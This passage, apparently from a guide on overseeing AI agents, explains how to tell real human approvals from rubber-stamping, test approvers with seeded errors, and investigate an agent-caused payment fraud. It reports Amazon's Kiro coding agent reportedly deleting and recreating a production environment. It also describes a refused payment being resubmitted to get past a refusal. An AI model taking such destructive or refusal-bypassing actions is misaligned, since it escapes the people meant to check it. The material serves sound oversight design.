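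Decision time can rule out a proper review but can't prove that one took place. In the completed record for the €48,000 payment, the manager, J. Berg, decided after 39 seconds, longer than the 33-second median for the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. A check for hasty approvals would therefore have missed it. Faster decisions aren't always worse. That screen and the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built both saved people time compared with a step-by-step log, without clearly changing their accuracy.

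The average time an approver spends on a request can hide very quick approvals. An approver who spends two seconds on each of 90 requests and five minutes on each of the other 10 averages about 32 seconds, which looks reasonable. The organization should look at the full distribution of times, and separately at the times for its riskiest actions. For batch approvals, it should also record how many items each click covered.

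Edits show that someone read at least part of a proposal. But correcting a spelling mistake in a payment reference counts as much as correcting an account number, unless the software distinguishes between them. Edits also become rarer as the agent improves, so a falling edit rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are less careful.

Refusals are informative only if someone finds out whether they were right. Appeals can help, but they cover a small and unrepresentative share of cases. A congressional committee chair noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of public health insurance, appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reports. So about 16 per cent of the refusals were overturned on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals would have been.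 These figures don't cover PxDx denials, for which Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. A lack of complaints doesn't prove that an organization's decisions are good, because it mostly reflects how many people bother to complain.

A log of the evidence that approvers opened is useful if the organization has decided in advance what evidence each kind of decision requires. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors didn't see patients' records, while Cigna maintains that the codes and the policy were enough. Berg opened the invoice and the purchase order, which a simple count would have recorded as two documents out of three, but not the history of the supplier's file, the only one that could have revealed the problem.

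High agreement between two approvers does not show that their approvals are real, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly. If two approvers each refuse 5 of the same 100 requests and have only one refusal in common, they agree on 92 requests, but they would agree on about 90.5 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

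A more useful test compares hurried decisions with unhurried ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes taking past cases, working out the right answer with enough time and resources, and checking what approvers caught under a normal workload. For the payment agent, an auditor could spend half an hour on each of 20 randomly chosen approvals a month. But if one payment in 1,000 is bad, the auditor will probably go years without seeing one.

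Poor reviewing also distorts what a company believes about its agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74 per cent relied primarily on human evaluation. If the evaluators approve everything, the agent will appear almost perfect.

### Agents that are more autonomous than their documents say

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consequence for approvals that aren't real. The draft, whose lead author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, describes a standard profile for each agent that a bank uses. The profile makes claims that others can test about how autonomous the agent is, where it works, what it may do and which controls contain it.

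The scale of autonomy runs from T0, for tools that only read or suggest, to T4. These are the levels that matter most for sign-offs:

| Level | What the agent does | Who or what steps in |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | Carries out a task in steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard | The person, when the agent asks |
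| T4 | Acts without approval inside fixed limits | Software that blocks anything else and brings the system to a safe state |

Under the draft, a setting that requires approval isn't enough for an agent to count as T2. The approval log must also show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or refuse a proposal. If it shows "consistently reflexive acceptance", the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. The draft also suggests testing approvers with wrong proposals that the software intercepts.

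Under the manufacturer's policy, a manager approves every large payment, which suggests T2. If the manager approves everything within two seconds, the agent is in effect making the payments alone, and the company should limit it accordingly, for example by lowering the cap on each transfer. The company should also stop telling its insurer that a person reviews every large payment.

T3 may even be too generous. An agent at that level is supposed to recognize when it needs help, but a company that relied on human approval may never have built that ability. If the agent also lacks T4-style limits, as it may, it has lost its only safeguard. The draft's label for agents whose fallback is unspecified, "unprofiled", arguably fits better. The draft requires a company with an unprofiled agent to fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

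The draft sets no numerical threshold for "reflexive" approval, and quick approvals with few edits could also come from reviewing a very reliable agent. A bank could therefore dispute what its log shows, and testing the approvers is a better way to settle the question. Under the draft, a bank can issue a basic profile from its own documents and settings without running any test, while the higher levels require tests by the bank or an independent assessor. A reader should therefore treat "T2" on a basic profile as the bank's own description.

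### What airports learned from planted threats

Airport security officers search X-ray images all day for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it.

Many countries require threat image projection at X-ray baggage checks, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The system is meant to improve detection, and it also identifies officers who miss too much. Planted threats can serve both purposes because they test officers and also make targets less rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

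But the planted images don't always look real. In the same study, screeners saw visual artifacts in 24 per cent of a representative sample. A screener who has learned to spot the artifacts could score well and still miss a real gun. Similarly, if the test invoices all had round amounts, an approver could learn to spot them that way.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also had trouble using its test results. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by Congress's watchdog, GAO, examined how the agency trains and tests its officers. HSToday, a security news site, quotes the audit's finding that airports' results were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. Some software was incompatible, and some couldn't upload the data automatically. The TSA had not done a nationwide analysis of the results it did receive. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand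 if necessary, and the TSA agreed.

Covert tests are the other established method. *Airport Passenger Screening* records that the TSA relied mainly on them in 2003, before it used projected images, and treated each result as a "snapshot". A 2005 audit, also called *Aviation Security*, warned that covert tests alone can't measure how well an individual screener performs. In 2015 the TSA found deficiencies in its own covert testing process, according to a later GAO audit.

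### Planting errors in an approval queue

An organization can test an approval queue with a seeded error, a deliberately wrong proposal that can never run. Before testing people this way, it should check that the gate itself works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following one action from the proposal to its lasting effect. The tester checks whether the approver receives the required evidence, whether a refusal blocks every route to the action, and whether a changed action needs a new approval. The writer's own approval queue failed this audit.

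#### Choosing the errors

Good seeded errors come from real incidents, near misses and proposals that someone refused for a good reason. A careful approver must be able to detect each one from the screen or a check the job requires. Two experienced people should first try to find each error, with plenty of time. If they can't, the test is unfair or the screen needs fixing.

| Seeded error for the payment agent | What a careful approver would find |
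|---|---|
| A supplier's account changed yesterday | A warning on the screen, and no record of a call |
| An invoice the company already paid, with a slightly different number | The earlier payment in the supplier's history |
| An amount in dollars entered as euros | The currency on the invoice |
| Five payments just below the limit, all to one account | The combined total |

#### Keeping them from running

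The company needs at least two safeguards to keep a seeded error from reaching the bank. If payments require a single-use token, the company can configure the authorization server never to issue one for a seeded request. The request should also use an account number that can't receive money. Before the tests start, someone should deliberately approve a seeded payment and confirm that nothing leaves the company.

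If testers seed an error by putting false bank details in a real supplier's file, a genuine payment could use those details. Using an invented supplier avoids this. The invented supplier's file should list a phone number that reaches the test team, because a good approver will call it. The team can then reveal the test before the approver alerts the police or freezes other payments.

To keep the log truthful, the approver's decision should also stay unchanged, and a later entry should identify the request as a test. Before each round, the company can list the test requests, compute a fingerprint of the list together with a secret random value, and store the fingerprint in the log's hash chain. After the round, it can give its auditor the list and the value. Without these steps, someone could approve a real fraud and later claim it was a test, or remove the tests that people failed.

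#### Varying the errors

Seeded errors should vary in type, size and how hard they are to spot, and software should choose their timing at random. Some should appear late in a session, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. The company should replace an error once several approvers have seen it, because approvers may tell each other about it.

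An overall score can hide a weakness in catching difficult errors, the kind a fraudster would presumably use. An approver who catches 38 of 40 easy errors but only 11 of 22 difficult ones still scores 79 per cent.

#### Dealing with people who miss them

When an approver misses an error, the test team should tell them soon afterward, show them where the evidence was, and ask what made the request look sound. The team should then check the conditions they were working under. Someone who missed an error in the thirty-second request of a session, with 23 more waiting, may need a smaller queue more than training.

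A single miss is weak evidence about an approver. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors has a 67 per cent chance of missing at least one of five, while someone who catches half has a 19 per cent chance of catching at least four of the five. Repeated misses over several months are a reason to give the approver training or fewer requests, and eventually to choose a different approver. Discipline makes sense mainly when someone has clearly stopped trying, for example by running a script that clicks "approve".

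### How many seeded errors are enough

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected detection rate p and a margin of error E, the usual formula at 95 per cent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

If approvers are expected to catch 80 per cent of seeded errors, estimating their catch rate to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 62 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01). If they then catch 50 of the 62, the estimated rate is 81 per cent and the true rate is probably between 71 and 90 per cent. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about four times as many seeded errors, 246.

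A manager who handles ten individual sign-offs a day could get one seeded error every second day, about 5 per cent of the queue, and would take about six months to complete 62 tests. Four approvers at the same pace would get there in a little over six weeks, but the result would describe only the team, because each person would have had just 15 or 16 tests. The formula also treats every test as independent, so if one approver catches nearly everything and another nearly nothing, the team's margin of error is wider than 10 points.

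If approvers catch all 30 seeded errors in a test, their true miss rate could still plausibly be near 10 per cent. With a miss rate of 9.5 per cent, they would have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to catch 299 seeded errors in a row.

These figures cover only seeded errors. Real frauds may be harder to spot, and the people who commit them are trying to deceive. Approvers may also be more alert because seeded errors arrive regularly, so the measured rate may hold only while the tests continue.

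### How much an approval is worth

Test results can also show how much an approval should change anyone's belief that an action is bad. The calculation needs two rates: how often people approve bad actions, and how often they approve good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives:

odds that an approved action is bad = odds before the approval × (unsafe approval rate ÷ benign approval rate)

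If the ratio is 1, an approval provides no evidence. Someone who approves everything would have a ratio of 1, as would someone who refuses at random. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence an approval provides.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe actions and 91.7 per cent of benign ones, a ratio of 0.60. With the best screen, the rates were 24.2 and 85.8 per cent, a ratio of 0.28. The table applies these rates to a queue in which 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe.

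| Screen | Ratio for an approval | Bad actions per 1,000 approved | Ratio for a refusal | Bad actions per 1,000 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 52 |
| Exact arguments | 0.48 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 54 |
| Chronological log | 0.37 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 52 |
| Consent ledger | 0.28 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 51 |

With the conventional prompt, requiring a person's approval removes only four of the ten bad actions in every 1,000. This is much less protection than most people would infer from the words "approved by the finance manager".

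The better screens made approvals more trustworthy but barely changed the accuracy of refusals. About 95 per cent of the refused actions in this queue would have been harmless, so a company should look more closely at a refused action rather than assume it has detected an attack.

These ratios are probably too favourable for real work. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, and people tend to miss a larger share of bad cases when they are rare. The gap between the log and the ledger could also be due to chance.

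A company can calculate its own ratio. If approvers let through 12 of 62 seeded errors (19 per cent) and approve 97 per cent of ordinary requests, nearly all of which are sound, the ratio of the two rates is 0.20. An insurer would learn more from that ratio than from a count of approvals.

### Gaming the measures

Approvers can leave a request open to make a quick decision look slow, and if the company counts the documents they open, they can open all of them without reading any. People who fear missing a seeded error may refuse anything slightly unusual, which raises their detection score but delays payments to honest suppliers. This shows up to some extent in the ratio, which gets worse when benign approvals fall without a matching fall in unsafe ones. The company should also count how many refused payments turned out to be fine.

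Managers can game the tests more effectively than approvers can, by choosing obvious errors, running the tests on quiet days, or dropping a failed test as "unrealistic". Someone who isn't responsible for the payment process should therefore choose the errors and report the results, including failed tests. The report should go to whoever decides how much work the approvers get.

No single measure should affect approvers' pay. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but people who get a monthly scorecard of cases cleared still learn what their employer counts. A company that sends approvers figures on their speed should also send their results on catching errors, or send neither.

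### Approvers' objections

Some approvers will see seeded errors as a trap set by their employer. They have a point, because the method depends on deceiving them, and the company could later use the results to blame them for a loss. The tests also take time from people who may already have too many requests to review.

The company can address most of these objections by agreeing on the rules before it starts. It should tell approvers that seeded errors exist and why, but not when to expect one. It should count the tests as part of the daily workload, let people see and dispute their own results, and give their managers only team totals unless the agreed process for repeated misses applies. In Germany, it will almost certainly also need the works council's agreement.

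If approvers still refuse, announced exercises with past near misses are a reasonable substitute. People will try harder than usual, so the score is best treated as an upper limit on everyday performance. Announcing a programme of ordinary seeded errors shouldn't spoil the results. Most of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through even though they knew someone was evaluating them.

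## Using the record after something goes wrong

Suppose the machine-parts supplier phones the manufacturer on Thursday 3 December to ask about its €48,000. The money went to a fraudster nine days earlier, and the record shows that J. Berg approved the payment. The manufacturer should call the bank at once, because the chance of getting the money back shrinks quickly. It should then find out what happened before deciding what to do about Berg.

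### The order of an investigation

The company should first preserve the evidence, before anyone repairs anything. It suspends automatic deletion and saves the versions of the harness, the payment policy and the approval screen that were in use on 24 November. It should also write to the provider the same day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some customers, by agreement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators need a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, since the agent may have changed it by the next morning.

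The investigator should be someone who didn't choose the agent, set its rules or manage the payment queue.

Next, the investigator compares the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the bank statement. All three should show €48,000 going to the account ending in 3456. If the bank paid a different account, the error happened after the approval, and Berg never approved the payment that went out. A missing entry leaves a question open. When several agents shared the work, the investigator may also have to combine their logs, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out.

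The comparison has to reach back well before 14:02 on Tuesday. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, including what the model had in front of it along the way and how much freedom the agent really had. Here the trajectory begins with Monday's email. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three kinds, and each calls for a different repair:

- System factors are design choices, such as a harness that lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details without a gate.
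- Contextual factors come from the surroundings, such as the fraudster's email.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled its task, such as treating the email as a confirmed change. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The agent's written reasoning can help with the last kind, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

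Following the trajectory also shows that the request in Berg's record was back in the queue at 10:58, after the deputy approver had correctly refused the payment at 10:47. Either the agent or a buyer who needed the parts may have bypassed the refusal by resubmitting the request.

The investigator then opens the saved copy of the screen and checks its fingerprint. The copy shows two warnings, one about the new account and one about the missing phone call. Neither mentions the deputy's refusal, so Berg may not have known about it.

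Anyone who knows that the payment was a fraud will find those two warnings obvious. A fairer test is to change the names, mix the screen in with twenty ordinary payments, and ask colleagues who haven't heard about the case to decide on each one. They will be more alert than usual, so if several of them approve the payment anyway, that counts strongly in Berg's favour, while refusals count only weakly against Berg.

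After reviewing what was on the screen, investigators should look at Berg's working conditions. Berg's pace that afternoon left less than two minutes for each approval, but the log doesn't show why one person had to handle that queue alone. The staff rota might, along with any emails in which Berg or others asked for help.

The last comparison is with normal practice. Suppose that in the past year Berg handled 12 payments to changed accounts and phoned the supplier in 10 cases, while colleagues phoned in 31 of 40. Berg and colleagues usually follow the rule, so something about that afternoon needs explaining. If colleagues had phoned in only 3 of 40 cases, the rule was mostly being ignored, and disciplining Berg would not make the next payment any safer. The comparison should include only similar payments, and with 12 cases a difference of one or two means nothing.

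By now the investigator can judge whether Berg did worse than a competent colleague would have done with the same screen, queue and instructions.

### What only people can explain

Berg had the invoice open for 11 seconds, but no log can establish what Berg understood or intended. The same record could come from a manager who took a bribe, one who misread a warning, or one who phoned the supplier but forgot to note the call.

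An interview can help tell them apart. It works better if Berg describes the afternoon first and sees the record afterwards, because people tend to fit their memories to a document once they have read it. The investigator can then show Berg the screen and ask what "Matches PO" covered, whether Berg knew that the deputy had refused, and what Berg usually does when an account changes. The investigator can check some of the answers against the phone records.

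After nine days, Berg may not remember one payment among dozens, and the company shouldn't treat "I don't remember" as an admission of fault. Before the interview, the company should tell Berg whether it may use the answers in a disciplinary case. It should also interview the deputy, the clerk who gave the agent its task and whoever drew up the rota, so that Berg isn't the only person asked to explain what happened. If there are signs of collusion, such as unexplained money, the company should bring in the police.

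Questioning a signer under oath exposed the "robo-signing" scandal in US mortgage lending. To foreclose on a home, lenders filed affidavits, sworn statements in which an employee vouched for the facts of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan signed them for the mortgage company GMAC. In 2009 the lender Fannie Mae moved to foreclose on Nicolle Bradbury's home in Maine. Legal Newsline reports that Fannie Mae relied partly on Stephan's affidavit and that the trial court held Bradbury liable, leaving only the amount to be settled. A few months later the court let her lawyer question Stephan, who testified that he didn't read the affidavits he signed.

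Stephan signed about 400 documents a day, according to International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure*. That leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The notary also falsely stated on the affidavits that Stephan had appeared and sworn in person, according to Justia's *Bradbury v. GMAC Mortgage, LLC*. The judge reversed the ruling against Bradbury and found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith. GMAC, by then renamed Ally, halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*.

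Many of Stephan's affidavits were probably accurate, but his signature was no longer useful as evidence for any of them because it couldn't help anyone tell which ones were. A company that catches an approver rubber-stamping has the same problem with everything that person approved before. It should re-examine those approvals, beginning with actions it can still reverse, and warn anyone who relied on them.

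### The moral crumple zone

Stephan signed the affidavits, but GMAC decided how many one person would sign. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how someone in that position can be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

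Elish's main examples are two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The press at first blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about a clogging problem that helped set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

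In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

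The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and the French investigators also named the design of the plane's feedback and the crew's training as causes. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. In a counterexample from the same article, the press blamed the computer, not the technicians, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish notes that by the time the story came out, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An approver's best protection may therefore be an employer that investigates before it announces a cause.

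Approvers are especially exposed to this kind of blame because a sign-off record usually names only the approver. It doesn't name the people who designed the screen, set the limits and cut the staff.

There is still a good case for naming a signer. Without one, each person involved can assume that someone else checked. Software can't answer to a court or a customer, and Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable. A person who will have to answer for a payment has a reason to demand a better screen or a shorter queue, and to refuse to sign if they get neither. The company also can't claim afterwards that nobody decided.

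GMAC is a difficult case for this view, because it had a named signer on every affidavit and was still careless. Naming someone seems to help only if that person can refuse and can get the conditions changed. Adding more names would also help. The record of the €48,000 payment could link to the people who approved the payment policy, accepted the agent for use and set the number of approvers.

An experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about being able to say no. Its 274 participants watched over a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies and chose an action in each. An AI system greyed out options it classed as unsafe, which left some people with six actions and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with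 two felt about as responsible as those with six.

Participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI system had left them the right answer in the earlier emergencies. They could have rejected it, but people in all groups rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, because that couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call options like this pseudo-choices and warn against using them to make oversight look real. The participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, and feeling responsible isn't the same as being careful. But a company gives its approvers much the same choice if they can refuse only by missing a deadline and being punished for it.

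### How people assign blame when AI was involved

Researchers have asked members of the public to judge professionals, mostly doctors, who followed or overrode AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

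| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears scans | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A follow-up study from Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether the order of work matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a scan that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read it before the warning, 53 per cent did, even though the patient suffered the same injury. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict the results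 of real trials, and that nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses something.

Whether the advice was conventional matters too. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose. American adults rated the doctor's decision for reasonableness on a seven-point scale. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, accepting it scored 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 and 5.03, close enough to count as equal. German adults and German doctors showed the same pattern, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The result also matches an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase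 Liability?*

"The AI told me to" does not seem to be a better excuse than "a colleague told me to". In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, but punished the person who had followed the advice as much in one case as in the other.

This evidence suggests that an approver's riskiest decision is to approve something an automated check has flagged. Berg did that, and an outsider would probably judge Berg much as the jurors judged the radiologist who missed what the AI had found. An approver who overrides a warning should write down what they checked and why they disagree. If there is time, they should also note their own view before looking at the agent's recommendation, as in the double reading. The company should keep a record of its checks' error rates, because jurors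 were more lenient when they knew the AI also made mistakes.

These results could lead approvers to give in to every recommendation. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns in Penn State's account that radiologists who wrongly disagree with AI will have it held against them. Radiologists who expect this may order unnecessary tests. Payment approvers usually have a safer option than the doctor in the cancer study, whose patient was harmed whatever the doctor decided. Refusing a doubtful transfer usually means a day's delay and a phone call.

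### Kiro and the AWS disruption

When an agent causes damage, a company may have its own reasons to blame a person. In mid-December 2025, a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went down. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's programming agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, put the interruption at 13 hours and stated that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

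Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. By its account, the event affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

Amazon also disputed the newspaper's account of a second incident, calling the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

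The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. Neither side disputes that someone had permissions they shouldn't have had, and Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. "User error" and "AI error" are poor categories here, because an agent with too much access can do more damage, faster, than an engineer typing commands. Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that doesn't establish whether Kiro asked that day, who answered or what the request looked like, all of which a published sign-off record would have shown.

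Afterwards, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, a safeguard that had been missing, according to the Financial Times. Amazon presented the change as learning from experience.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages at Amazon's online shop. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

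But NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day rule requiring two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Both could be true, because that rule applied whether or not anyone had used AI. According to the internal documents behind the report, one outage that lost 6.3 million orders came from a change that had skipped the formal approval process.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times also saw two versions of a document for the meeting about these outages, and that only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Someone may have removed the phrase because it was wrong. An investigation should keep every draft of its findings and record the reason for each change to the listed causes, so that nobody has to guess.

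### Dividing responsibility

For the €48,000, the manufacturer could divide responsibility in several ways.

| Basis | Who answers for the loss | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Berg | Quick, and needs only a name | Ignores the screen and the queue |
| Control | Everyone who could have prevented it, according to what they controlled | Points to what needs fixing | Slow, and needs a detailed record |
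| Company first | The manufacturer, which then looks for others to share the cost | The supplier doesn't have to wait | The company may never look for the cause |
| Contract | The manufacturer and the provider, as they agreed beforehand | Predictable and easier to insure | The stronger party usually writes the terms |

A combination works best. The company should answer to outsiders, because the supplier delivered its parts and has no way of knowing who approved what. In many countries the law already makes employers answer for mistakes that their staff make at work. The contract can settle how the manufacturer and the provider share the cost. Inside the company, control is the fairest basis:

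- The approver answers for the decision, given what the screen showed and how much time there was.
- The approver's manager answers for the queue, the deadlines and the choice of approver.
- The deployer, here the manufacturer, answers for the rules on which actions stop, the agent's access and the phone-call policy.
- The provider answers for whether the software works as described, for example whether it holds a payment until someone approves it.

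In the invented case, Berg overlooked two clear warnings and deserves some of the blame. The manufacturer deserves more because it let one person work through that queue, allowed a refused request to return without a label, and had no separate approval gate for changes of bank details. The provider's share depends on whether its software could have displayed the earlier refusal and the manufacturer had turned that feature off.

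The law limits these choices. German labour courts, for instance, don't let an employer recover a loss from an employee who was only slightly negligent. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals. A company that loses money would still have to rely on its contract with the provider.

### The legal risk of a detailed record

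A record as detailed as Berg's can hurt the company that keeps it. In a lawsuit, the other side may obtain it and learn that 23 requests were waiting and that a colleague had already refused the payment. Some lawyers will therefore advise keeping less.

That advice doesn't account for what happens to companies with thin records, such as Uber in Amsterdam. A thin record also leaves the approver without a defence. Whatever the record contains, the opposing side can question Berg under oath, as Bradbury's lawyer questioned Stephan.

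Deleting records once a dispute is likely is far riskier than having them. If a US federal court finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. Companies should therefore fix retention periods in advance and apply them to good and bad approvals alike. The log should contain facts, such as times and queue lengths, while opinions about who was at fault belong in the investigation file. The log usually isn't protected from disclosure, but the investigation file may be, depending on the country, and a lawyer can advise on this.

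A company's greatest legal risk comes from problems it recorded and then ignored. The Maine judge was particularly troubled that GMAC's careless signing was not new, and pointed to a 2006 Florida court order requiring the company to improve its procedures. If the manufacturer's own reports had shown an overloaded payment queue every month since spring, a court could reach a similar view of its managers. Managers can reduce that risk by adding approvers or cutting the agent's workload when the reports first show the problem, and by recording the date of the change.
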